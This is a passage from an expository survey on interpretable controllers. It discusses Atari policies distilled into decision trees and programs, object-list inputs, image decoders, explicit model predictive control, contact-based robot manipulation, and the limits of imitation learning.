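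The compressor uses only comparisons and subtractions, so it is unlikely to be making the decisions itself. A person can also look at its patterns, which for Qbert include the starting screen, lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy. However, each pattern covers the whole screen, so the same enemy in another place may need a different pattern. The compressor's choice of patterns also depends on what it has already subtracted. A reader of the 282 weights would have to keep all this in mind, along with the neurons' previous outputs.

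A separate decoder is not always necessary. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved programs that take the red, green and blue pixel values directly. Each program has at most 40 steps, such as averaging, comparing two values or selecting part of the image, and most programs use only some of them. Wilson and colleagues report that many programs were competitive with the best methods of the time, and that reading them revealed simple but effective strategies.

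A good Atari score does not prove that a controller uses the screen. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier comparison on 61 games in which controllers that received fixed random noise did best on seven, while those that received pixels did best on five. The noise carried no information about the game, so those controllers must have learned a fixed sequence of actions. In a more extreme case, one of the Ms. Pac-Man networks that Qian and colleagues distilled chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its decision tree was a single leaf, readable only because the policy ignores the game.

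### Trusting a decoder without reading it

Named variables are useful even when the decoder that produces them is opaque, because people can check them against the image. For example, anyone can see whether the pole is leaning left. Ye and colleagues added random errors to the decoder's outputs, which sharply reduced the reward, and then replaced the outputs with the true values one variable at a time. The reward rose as they corrected more variables. They needed the true values to make these corrections, but they didn't need to understand the decoder.

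Nobody can make the same check on "feature 13" in Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree, because there is no true value to compare it with. When they asked a language model to explain one of the tree's decisions, the explanation was that feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. As in Ms. Pac-Man, trees built on such features lost almost no score in RoadRunner, reaching 99% and 103% of the scores of two networks.

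A method can find how many variables describe a system without identifying what each one means. Chen and colleagues first train a network to predict the next frames of a video. They then estimate how many variables are needed to describe the network's internal codes by counting how many other codes lie within a small distance of each one. If the distance doubles, the count doubles when the codes lie along a line and quadruples when they lie on a surface. A final network compresses each code to the estimated number of variables. For a pendulum, it would produce two numbers that suffice for prediction, but each could be a mixture of angle and velocity.

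Small decoding errors can greatly reduce a controller's reward. Raman and colleagues tested cart-pole controllers that use three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a velocity is above a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best reward was 77 when the decoder answered each question correctly 95% of the time, but only 43 at 85% accuracy. If errors are independent, all three answers are right 86% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second. Their decoder for images reached only 85%, mainly because velocities are hard to read from images.

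Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the worst case. Raman and colleagues prove that even if every question has an almost perfect decoder, the decoders' few errors can make the agent confuse the two states it most needs to tell apart. A decoder for a self-driving car could be right on 99.9% of images and still miss every pedestrian in a wheelchair. To detect this failure, testers would need to know which images to look for.

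The errors also depend on where the policy takes the agent. As a cart-pole controller improves, the images it receives change from mostly falling poles to mostly upright ones. Ye and colleagues therefore alternated between training the decoder and training the policy, asking for new labels each time. When they collected all 500 labels at once, the controller earned 53% of the maximum reward. With labels from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, it earned less than 25%. Newer models may label images better, but whoever supplies the labels would still have to check them.

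### Carrots, cloth and faces

For some tasks, nobody knows a short list of variables that could replace the image. Suh and Tedrake (2020), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Visual Foresight*, had a robot push diced carrots into a target area on a cutting board. The pieces overlap and touch, so they are hard even to count in a photograph. The robot works with a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels instead of tracking the pieces. It predicts the image that would follow each possible push, then chooses the push that leaves the carrot pixels closest to the target on average.

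Suh and Tedrake compared several ways to predict the next image. The simplest is a linear map, in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, if a row has five pixels with brightnesses p₁ to p₅, and a push sweeps the contents of pixels 2 and 3 into pixel 4, the new row is p₁, 0, 0, p₂ + p₃ + p₄, p₅. Each entry is a sum, so the rule is linear. A rule for carrot positions would need an "if", because a carrot at 2 or 3 moves to 4 and any other carrot stays where it is. The pixel description therefore has simpler dynamics, even though it uses more numbers.

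| Prediction method | Training examples | Prediction error | Gathers simulated carrots | Gathers real carrots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 5,000 | 1.858 | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network, images aligned with the push | 5,000 | 2.537 | Yes | No |
| Neural network, original images | 23,000 | 2.062 | No | – |
| Hand-written rule | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The network trained on the original images had a lower prediction error than the other network but failed at the task. It sometimes predicted that carrots would disappear instead of moving, so the robot kept making a push that changed nothing. Suh and Tedrake expect that some deep network would beat the linear map with enough data and the right design, but note that nobody knows a reliable way to find it.

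The linear map has about a million weights for each length of push, too many to read one by one. But when Suh and Tedrake displayed the weights as pictures, they found a simple pattern. Pixels outside the path of the push stay the same, pixels inside it become empty, and their contents pile up in front. The hand-written rule does almost the same thing by removing the carrot pixels from the path and scattering them just ahead of it. The rule took 27 seconds to choose a push, compared with one second for the linear map, and needed more pushes for large piles. Still, it shows that a controller can work from images and be readable without an opaque decoder or a short list of variables.

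Suh and Tedrake mention cloth and fluids as other materials whose physical state may be no simpler than their image. A towel can fold in many ways, but how many of its details matter depends on the task. A robot that drops towels into a basket can ignore the folds, but one that judges whether a shirt is neatly folded cannot. The method of Chen and colleagues could estimate how many variables describe a towel's motion, but not how many of them matter for a particular decision. Its estimates are also hard to verify for complicated systems. Chen and colleagues had no true number for videos of flames and a lava lamp, so they could only judge whether the estimates looked reasonable.

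Suppose a hospital robot should call a nurse whenever a patient's face shows pain. Once the decoder reports "pain", the rest of the policy is one line, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in the decoder. The hospital could compare the decoder's reports with nurses' judgements, but this would not reveal which facial cues the decoder uses. A decoder that reported named movements, such as a lowered brow or tightened eyelids, would be easier to check. But the list of movements might leave out cues that nurses use without being able to name them, and the robot would then miss some patients in pain.

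## How much does it help if the world comes as objects?

In many Atari games, a policy can be just a few lines long if it is given a list of the objects on the screen, because the best move depends on the relative positions of a handful of them. A list helps less when a game depends on walls, involves many objects of the same kind or requires switching between strategies. People also design the lists, and their choices can solve part of the problem.

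### What the list contains

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides software that turns each frame of more than 40 Atari games into a list of the objects in it. Each entry gives an object's category, such as "ball", its colour, and the position and size of the box around it. The change in position between two frames gives the object's velocity. In Pong, the list contains three moving objects (the ball and two paddles) and the two scores.

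OCAtari can find objects by their colours and usual positions on the screen, or read them from the game console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster. For each game, the researchers had to work out what the bytes mean by comparing them with the objects' positions during play and by changing them to see what happened on the screen. Memory also contains information that a single frame can lack. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, for example, but the memory method lists them even when they are invisible. An agent that receives the list may therefore have an easier task than one that receives pixels.

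### The cost of one diagonal comparison

A Pong player constantly needs to know whether the ball is above the paddle. On a plot of ball height against paddle height, the boundary between "above" and "below" is a diagonal line. As in MountainCar, a tree needs only one test if it can compare the two heights directly, but a staircase of tests if each test can use only one coordinate.

Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at any of 160 heights. The smallest tree of single-coordinate tests that compares the two heights exactly needs 318 tests. It handles one height at a time, with one test on the paddle and one on the ball. If mistakes are acceptable whenever the two heights differ by less than 8 pixels, 19 tests are enough. The tree has to repeat these tests in every branch that needs the comparison.

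In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled neural networks for eight Atari games into trees and converted the trees into Python programs. Trees that tested only single coordinates did not come close to the networks' scores, even with many tests. When the trees could also test the difference between two coordinates, programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of the eight games. For Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough to beat them. These tests are easy to read because the difference between two objects' positions is a distance, and the difference between an object's current and previous positions is its speed.

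Neural networks depend less than decision trees on being given relations such as distance and speed. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed such relations from their agents' inputs. The decision trees' scores fell in six of nine games, but the neural networks' scores fell noticeably only in Seaquest. A network can subtract one position from another internally, which a tree of threshold tests cannot do.

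Adding relations makes the search for a policy harder. Seaquest's list has 172 numbers, which form 14,706 pairs. Kohler and colleagues' method ran out of memory in games with lists this long. They solved this by removing numbers that never change during play, which left Seaquest with 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs.

### Programs written by a language model

For the walking robots, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write features and a search fit the weights. For Atari, the language model wrote the whole controller, including its constants. The model received an object list from OCAtari but no description of the game's dynamics. After each episode, it received its current program, a record of play and the score, and revised the program. Each run had 20 episodes, with one language model call per episode.

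Ahmed and colleagues compared these programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The programs scored higher in all six games when PPO was trained for 100,000 steps. When PPO was trained for 20 million steps, the programs still scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lower in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In most games, the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps.

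The best Pong program is short enough to check by hand. Without its safety checks and with clearer names, it reads:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < target - 4:
    return "down"
elif paddle.y > target + 4:
    return "up"
else:
    return "noop"
```

Here `ball.dy` is how far the ball moves vertically in one time step, and y increases down the screen. An earlier version aimed at the ball's current height and kept the paddle still whenever it was within 8 pixels of that height. Suppose the ball is at 100 and moving down 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 104. The earlier version does nothing, because the paddle is only 4 pixels from its target. The later version aims for 115, where the ball will be in five steps if it doesn't bounce, so it moves the paddle down.

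The earlier version lost its game by 8 points, and the later one won by 18. The revision changed both the target and the tolerance, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. When the same language model picked every move itself instead of writing a program, it scored −17.

Each program played only one episode during its run, and each published score is the median, over three runs, of the best score in a run's 20 episodes. That best score can overstate how well the program usually plays. Revisions also often made things worse, with 72% of the 360 episodes scoring below the run's best score so far.

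### When the physics changes

Ahmed and colleagues also tested their method on Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes. They produced three programs on the standard game, all of which survived to the 20,000-step limit, and then changed the game in eight ways. Without adjustment, all three also reached the limit with stronger gravity, gravity that increased partway through, air resistance and narrower gaps.

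In five cases where a program failed, the researchers kept its structure and refitted only its constants. Three then reached the limit, and the other two improved. Refitting did not help when gravity was reversed, because the program flaps when the bird is too low, and a new constant can move that threshold but cannot make the program flap when the bird is too high.

The published Flappy Bird program is also simpler than it looks. Three of its tests return "do nothing" whether they are true or false. All three involve the bird's vertical speed, so speed affects the program's decisions only near the top of the screen. A reader skimming the code would probably think it used speed throughout.

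### Decision trees, game by game

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). A SCoBot takes a list of objects, computes relations between them and passes the results to a small neural network, which the researchers then distill into a decision tree. For "guided" SCoBots, they also removed inputs that they considered irrelevant, and in some games added extra rewards. The table compares SCoBots with a PPO network that receives pixels, after 20 million frames of training for each agent:

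| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Network with pixels | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
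| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the pixel networks, but this depends on the short training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), PPO networks trained for 200 million frames scored 13,525 in Kangaroo and 8,588 in Asterix, well above the SCoBots. The small Atari policies of Kohler and colleagues also performed worse, on average, than the networks they copied.

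The worst result, in Skiing, reflects the difficulty of learning the game more than the limits of trees. The player loses points for every second, and the reward for passing between flags comes only at the end of the run. The unguided SCoBot and the pixel network both did worse than random play, which scores −17,098. The guided SCoBot, which received an extra reward for approaching the flags and for speed, came much closer to the human score.

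In Tennis, too, the difficulty was partly in finding a good program. None of Kohler and colleagues' programs matched the network, even with 64 nodes. Tennis resembles Pong, but the players also move up and down the court and play from both ends. Kohler and colleagues therefore distilled one 32-node program for each end and added a test that chooses between them. The combination beat the single 64-node program, so the original search had missed a better program of nearly the same size. The guided SCoBot scored exactly 0 in every Tennis run, which is harder to interpret because an agent that avoids finishing any points would get the same score.

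Failure is more persistent in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to watch an oxygen supply. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, one type of network scored 18,170, while the guided SCoBot scored 2,411. A tree has no loops, so a rule such as "avoid every enemy" needs a separate copy for each enemy on the list. Kohler and colleagues suggest adding loops to the policy language. Python already has loops, and the Flappy Bird program uses one to find the next pair of pipes.

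Mazes cause a different problem, because OCAtari treats walls as background. Its object list for Ms. Pac-Man includes the ghosts but not the corridors. A readable rule can't steer around walls that are missing from its inputs unless it stores the layout itself. Delfosse and colleagues name mazes and platform games as the main limit of object lists, and suggest adding path-finding methods.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

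The SCoBot for Pong scored well, but its tree showed that it largely ignored the ball and chose moves by comparing its own paddle's height with the opponent's. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are 99.6% correlated. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable signal, because the ball flickers.

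They tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the pixel network fell to the level of random play. The network's dependence on seeing the opponent had been harder to notice because importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player.

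Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the object list and trained a new agent. It scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent, so Pong does have a good policy that ignores the opponent.

Kohler and colleagues found the same shortcut in one of the six tests of their own Pong program. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that test, without retraining. The edited program did as well as the original in the normal game, and it kept its score in a version where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, which breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. In Seaquest, they added one line that makes the submarine surface when it has a diver to bring back. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

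In Pong, reading the tree suggested the problem, and testing on an altered game confirmed it. A reader of Ahmed and colleagues' Pong program can rule out the shortcut without running a test, because the opponent's paddle does not appear in the code.

### Easier games, lower scores

The shortcut in Pong is one of many. Blüml and colleagues made altered versions of Atari games by changing the console's memory during play. Most of their changes should make a game easier or only change how it looks. These are the scores of PPO networks trained on pixels in the original games:

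| Change | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 | −15 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 | 8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 | −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 |

The zero in Kangaroo is probably related to the reward. The goal is to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, and an agent that has learned to punch them has nothing left to do once they are gone.

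The researchers also had about 130 people play 15 of the games and one altered version of each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in one and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Agents that received object lists were barely affected by new colours, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores sharply. SCoBots with decision trees did best, losing less than 30% of their score in nine of the 15 games. This measure compares each agent with its own original score, so a weak agent can look robust. Even with cues such as colour removed, an object list can contain objects that mislead the agent, such as the opponent's paddle.

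### Who supplies the objects?

In all of these experiments, people decided what would count as an object. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen bar, no policy based on the list can learn to surface when the oxygen runs low. Leaving things out can also help, as it did in Pong, but experts don't always know what to leave out. In Boxing, the guided SCoBot scored 69 and the unguided one 97. The guided version's inputs lacked the objects' previous positions, among other things, but Delfosse and colleagues did not test whether this caused the lower score.

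People can also supply part of the strategy. Ahmed and colleagues instruct the language model to react to relative positions, and warn that a policy based on where things are now "will act too late". That is almost exactly the change that improved the Pong program. The names in the list are further hints, since a language model that reads "ball" and "player" can use what it has learned about Pong. Replacing the names with a, b and c would show how much of the result depends on them.

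Relations that are easy to read in Atari can be meaningless elsewhere. In Atari, subtracting one position from another makes sense because both are in pixels. Kohler and colleagues also distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies fixed amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. Their program copied every decision, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen. The expert's rule depends only on the number of days since planting, but this is hard to see in the program because its tests can use only single variables and differences between them.

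Programs can also learn to find objects. The *OCAtari* paper compares two such methods, SPACE and SPOC, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. SPACE averaged 31.5 and SPOC 77.3, compared with 93.9 for the hand-built memory method. In Tennis, SPOC scored only 40.2. These results are from 2023, and Atari objects of a few pixels are unusually hard to detect.

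A policy may not need perfect detection. Delfosse and colleagues trained neural SCoBots on object lists with 5% of the objects missing and random position errors of about 3 pixels. Only the agent for Kangaroo did noticeably worse. But the lists were still based on the correct object categories, so the experiment did not test what happens when nobody knows which categories to use.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method that needs less information about each object. It masks the background and gives the rest of the image to a neural network, with no list of named quantities. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, networks with these masks scored 18 in normal Pong and 12 against the opponent that stands still, while the ordinary pixel network fell to −15 against that opponent. So part of the benefit of objects comes from removing distractions. However,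 the method still needs something to find the objects, and nobody can read the network it produces.

Outside games, the difficulty is often choosing the objects, as with the diced carrots in the previous section. With automatic image compressors, nobody has to choose them, but the outputs may mean nothing to a reader. For tasks like these, no known method reliably finds a vocabulary that is both sufficient for good control and meaningful to a reader.

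## Does physical contact force controllers to be complex?

Physical contact can make the exact best policy for a task extremely long, but it doesn't rule out a short policy that works well. Contact can also simplify control, because a wall or a finger can push an object into a known position without sensing. For varied jobs such as sorting the objects on a table, the most reliable robot controllers in 2026 rely on large AI models. These models write readable code, but much of the computation happens outside it.

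### One finger, three equations

Suppose a finger presses down on a half-kilogram book on a very slippery table, and friction from the finger can push the book sideways with at most 2 newtons. If the finger accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², the book moves with it, because that takes only 1.5 newtons. Matching an acceleration of 6 m/s² would take 3 newtons, so the finger slides across the cover and the book accelerates at only 4 m/s². If the finger lifts off, the book coasts. Each case has its own equation of motion, and a small change in what the finger does can switch the book from one equation to another.

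Jin and Posa (2022), in *Task-Driven Hybrid Model Reduction for Dexterous Manipulation*, write the switch between touching and not touching as three conditions: the gap between two surfaces is never negative, the force between them is never negative, and at least one of these quantities is always zero. A contact mode specifies which surfaces touch and whether each touching pair sticks or slides.

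Each contact can be apart, sticking or sliding, so four contacts have 3⁴ = 81 modes. Over ten time steps, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible sequences of modes.

This count is rough. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) lists four modes per contact for motion in a plane, counting sliding left and sliding right separately. But many combinations are impossible. For example, the two feet of a rigid bench cannot slide in opposite directions on a flat floor. According to *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021), the number of modes for a single object grows as a power of the number of contacts, not exponentially, and is usually between 50 and 400. Even 50 modes per step still give about 10¹⁷ sequences over ten steps.

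### A short problem with a long table

Model predictive control (MPC) is a widely used kind of planner. At every step, it uses a model to find the next few actions that minimise an objective function while respecting limits, such as the strength of a motor. It takes the first of these actions, observes the result and plans again.

The pole from the section on balancing shows what limits do to a policy. Its best rule was u = −1.618x, where x is the tilt and u the correction. Now suppose that the motor can apply a correction of at most 1 in either direction. A controller that plans one step ahead, and counts all later costs as 4.236x² as before, follows this table:

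| Tilt | Correction |
|---|---|
| Below −0.618 | 1 |
| From −0.618 to 0.618 | −1.618x |
| Above 0.618 | −1 |

Writing out such a table in advance is called explicit MPC. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) credits the idea to Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos. When the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the limits are linear, the best plan is a linear function of the state (plus a constant) for each combination of limits that the plan reaches. The policy is therefore a list of regions, each with its own linear rule. With m limits there are 2ᵐ combinations, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with m.

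The same paper gives the example of an object whose position and velocity must stay between −10 and 10. The force on it must stay between −1 and 1, and the controller plans ten steps ahead. This makes 60 limits and about 10¹⁸ combinations of them. Most combinations never occur (for example, a force cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once), and the regions that remain fit in one small diagram.

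Larger problems need larger tables. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) considers a chain of vehicles connected by springs and dampers. The number of regions in the ordinary table grows explosively once the controller plans ten or more steps ahead or the chain has more than three vehicles. Splitting the problem into smaller ones reduces the total to 432 regions, which take up 287 kilobytes, or about 36,000 numbers at eight bytes each. The controller also has to reconcile the answers from the smaller problems by repeated calculation.

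A better notation can shorten the table as well. The three rows for the pole fit on one line:

`u = max(-1, min(1, -1.618 * x))`

Combinations of "max" and "min" like this one can represent any continuous policy made of linear pieces. *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) builds them from sample points, without computing every region first. The result matches the exact policy in the regions around the sample points, and under mild conditions everywhere. Other methods save memory by storing a rule only once when several regions share it, or by training a neural network to imitate the table, as in *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018), though the network loses the table's readable rules.

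Contact adds regions because it acts like another limit, an inequality that is either binding or not. *Fast Non-Parametric Learning to Accelerate Mixed-Integer Programming* (2019) points out that in systems with contact, different regions correspond to different sequences of modes. A complete table might therefore need an enormous number of entries, one for each sequence. The optimisation problem that defines the table stays short, so this is another case of a short model with a long policy.

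### Most modes hardly matter

A good controller has to handle only the possibilities counted above that occur under its control. Jin and Posa tested how much this reduces the problem. They generated random systems with 20 state variables and three inputs, whose equations switch between linear pieces as contact equations do. Random actions took each system through nearly 3,000 modes. They then fitted much simpler models, used them for MPC on the original systems, and refitted them to the states the controller visited.

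| Modes allowed in the simple model | Modes used, on average | Extra cost compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 7.1 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 16.2 | 0.9% |

A model with two modes was almost as useful as one with sixteen. The simple models were not accurate in general. The eight-mode model's prediction error was 16.6% on random actions but 1.9% on the controller's own. The real system still passed through about 50 modes under this controller, so the model treated many of them as the same.

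Random equations might be easier to simplify than real contact, so Jin and Posa also simulated a three-fingered hand turning and moving a cube. They estimate that this system has thousands of modes. A model with at most 32 modes was enough for the hand to learn both tasks within minutes. They had no exact model of this system to compare with, so the loss from simplifying is unknown.

In the form they use, this model has 294 numbers, which would fit on a page. It is harder to read than its length suggests because its modes do not correspond exactly to physical events such as "the second finger is sliding". A person also could not work out an action by hand, because the controller plans five steps ahead, which allows up to 32⁵ (about 34 million) sequences of modes. A numerical solver searches for the best plan without listing them all.

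### Contact that removes uncertainty

Suppose a rectangular block, twice as long as it is wide, lies on a table at an unknown angle, and a gripper with two parallel jaws closes on it. If friction is negligible, the block turns until either its long sides or its short sides lie flat against the jaws, so one squeeze leaves only two possible angles. The long sides end up against the jaws if they started within about 63 degrees of parallel to them, and the short sides do otherwise.

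The gripper now opens, turns 45 degrees and squeezes again. In both cases the long sides start 45 degrees from the jaws, so the squeeze leaves them flat against the jaws. The whole policy is "squeeze, turn 45 degrees, squeeze". It needs no sensor, and it works for every starting angle.

Ken Goldberg proved in 1993 that a fixed sequence of gripper squeezes can orient any polygonal part, though it cannot separate orientations that the part's symmetry makes indistinguishable to the gripper. A policy with no conditional branches can therefore handle this whole class of contact tasks. A few years earlier, Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason had a robot tilt a tray so that a part slid along the tray's walls and into its corners. For some parts, a fixed sequence of tilts left only one possible orientation.

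*Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation* (Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues, 2022) calls actions like these "manipulation funnels", a term from Mason. The entrance of a funnel is the set of states from which the action works, and the exit is the smaller or better-known set in which it ends. If the exit of one funnel lies inside the entrance of the next, a robot can perform both actions in a row without checking the result of the first. A policy needs separate branches only for situations that require different actions, and a funnel merges such situations before the next action.

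Passive walking machines, which walk down a gentle slope with no motor or controller, do something similar while moving. A simplified version is a wheel with eight spokes, no rim and all its weight at the hub. When a spoke hits the ground, the impact removes half of the wheel's energy of motion, and rolling down to the next spoke adds a fixed amount, G. A wheel that starts with energy 3G has 2G after the next impact, then 1.5G, then 1.25G, approaching a steady value of G. The impact that makes the equations switch also corrects the error, halving it with every step as long as the wheel has enough energy to roll over each spoke.

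Contact can also spread states apart. When a die hits a table, tiny differences in the throw make it land on different faces. A designer who wants a short policy has to find contacts that bring states together and avoid those that spread them apart.

### A hand that turns a cube without sensing it

Turning an object within one hand is among the harder contact tasks because the fingers repeatedly touch the object, slide and let go. OpenAI had trained neural networks to do it with a five-fingered robot hand. Bhatt and colleagues used a soft hand, whose silicone fingers bend as air fills them, and tried the simplest method they could think of. They watched their own hands turn a cube, then imitated the motion by moving sliders on a mixing board. Each slider controlled the air in one of the soft hand's 16 actuators.

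They saved 13 of these hand positions and had a computer move smoothly from one to the next. The controller therefore consists of 13 × 16 = 208 numbers and their timing. It uses no sensors, no model of the hand or the cube, and no machine learning. The main steps are:

1. The little finger rises and pushes the cube towards the middle of the hand.
2. The thumb and ring finger close on the cube from opposite sides.
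3. The ring finger curls and spins the cube by 90 degrees, and the fingers on either side stop it from going further.
4. The thumb pushes the cube flat against the ring finger.
5. The fingers shift the cube back to where it started.

Because the cube ends where it began, the hand can repeat the sequence. It turned a Rubik's cube 140 times in a row before dropping it. The same 208 numbers also worked for cubes of other sizes, a cuboid and a cylinder. They worked whether each turn took 0.8 seconds or over a minute. With a wooden cube 4.5 cm wide, the starting position could vary by 3.5 cm in one direction and 4.5 cm in the other, and the angle by 23 degrees.

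Motion tracking supported the funnel explanation. In 33 successful trials, the cube's starting positions were widely scattered, but its final positions fell within a narrow range. Spinning the cube increased the scatter in one direction, but the steps before and after kept it small enough for the sequence to continue.

The controller works only for certain objects and starting positions. It cannot turn spheres or pyramids, and it drops cubes that start too close to the fingertips. Objects that are too heavy bend the fingers out of place. The controller also cannot detect a failure, so it continues the same movements even when the hand is empty.

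A reader can predict every command this controller will give, and most steps have an obvious purpose, but predicting what the cube will do is much harder. Bhatt and colleagues consider the contact forces too complex to model analytically, so they learned the limits by experiment. The controller can also be short because the hand is soft. Soft fingers adapt to an object's shape by themselves, and *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) notes that such hands can grasp firmly without touch sensors or planning. A rigid hand that received the same commands would probably need sensors and corrections. The soft hand therefore handles some of the complexity that would otherwise be in the policy.

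Many researchers who work with soft hands still use learned policies. In *KineSoft* (2025), one such policy unscrewed a bottle cap in 17 of 20 trials. *KineSoft* compared it with another learned policy, which never succeeded, so the result does not show whether a script would have worked.

### When a copy of a good controller fails

Robots often learn contact tasks from demonstrations, and small policies trained this way can perform badly. This does not show that the tasks need complex policies, because copying can fail for other reasons. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that it can fail even when the expert is simple and there is no contact.

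A small example with one variable x shows the core of the problem. The learner knows that it faces one of two systems, but not which:

| System | Next x | Expert's rule | Next x under its own expert | Next x under the other expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5x + u | u = −0.6x | −0.1x | 1.1x |
| B | 0.5x − u | u = 0.6x | −0.1x | 1.1x |

Each system is stable without control input and more stable under its own expert. If every demonstration starts at x = 0, both experts always choose u = 0, and their demonstrations are identical. A learner that picks the wrong rule turns a deviation of 0.01 into one larger than 1 within 50 steps.

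In this version, the learner could stay safe by always choosing 0. The full construction adds variables so that always choosing 0 would imitate the expert poorly. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the learner's error both on the states the expert visits and when the learned policy runs by itself for H steps. Their theorem gives a family of tasks where the error on the expert's states can be as small as ε, a quantity that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. But for any method that produces smooth, memoryless policies whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state, there is some task in the family where the error when the policy runs by itself is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

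The theorem covers every way of learning from the recordings alone, including methods that are given the cost function. It doesn't apply if the learner is given the dynamics, because the learner can then consider only policies that keep the system stable. Plain copying also works if the demonstrations are spread out enough to show how the expert corrects deviations. But if the systems may be unstable when left alone, no form of policy avoids the exponential growth.

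The theorem does not cover two common techniques in robot learning. In action chunking, the policy outputs several actions and executes them all before observing the state again. Diffusion policies generate actions by a random process that can vary with the state. On a simulated system built to be hard, ordinary copying did worst, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Because the system was stable by itself, sending no commands eventually did better than all of them.

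None of this shows that a task lacks a simple policy. The expert is smooth, deterministic and memoryless, so a good policy of the required form exists by assumption, and the difficulty is finding it. A smooth function can still have a very long description, however. If a large diffusion policy beats a small smooth one trained on the same recordings, it may be because the large policy copies the expert more safely rather than because the task needs a policy that large. Distillation can avoid the problem when it can query the teacher in new situations, as Verma and colleagues did with their racing programs.

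### What a robot program leaves out

A program that a person can read before the robot moves would be a transparent controller for contact tasks. The best evidence that such programs exist comes from *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026). Seven of the researchers wrote Python scripts for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. After debugging, the scripts succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average.

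The scripts are readable because they call other software. A command such as "grasp the cube" can stand for several steps:

- A neural network finds the cube's pixels in the camera image.
- Geometry routines turn the pixels and depth readings into a position and an angle for the gripper.
- A solver calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there.
- A motion planner may look for a path that avoids collisions.

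The solver and planner follow published algorithms, so a person could check them, but not by hand in a reasonable time. The neural network is an opaque decoder like those in the section on images. A low-level controller then turns the planned path into motor commands. Using one word for the entire sequence shortens the program as `policy.predict` does, by hiding the computation.

Fu and colleagues also had 12 language models write the programs. The average success rate fell as the researchers replaced ready-made skills with lower-level functions, and no model's first attempt with the lowest-level functions matched the human scripts. Their system, which let models revise their code after seeing the results, matched the scripts on four of the seven tasks.

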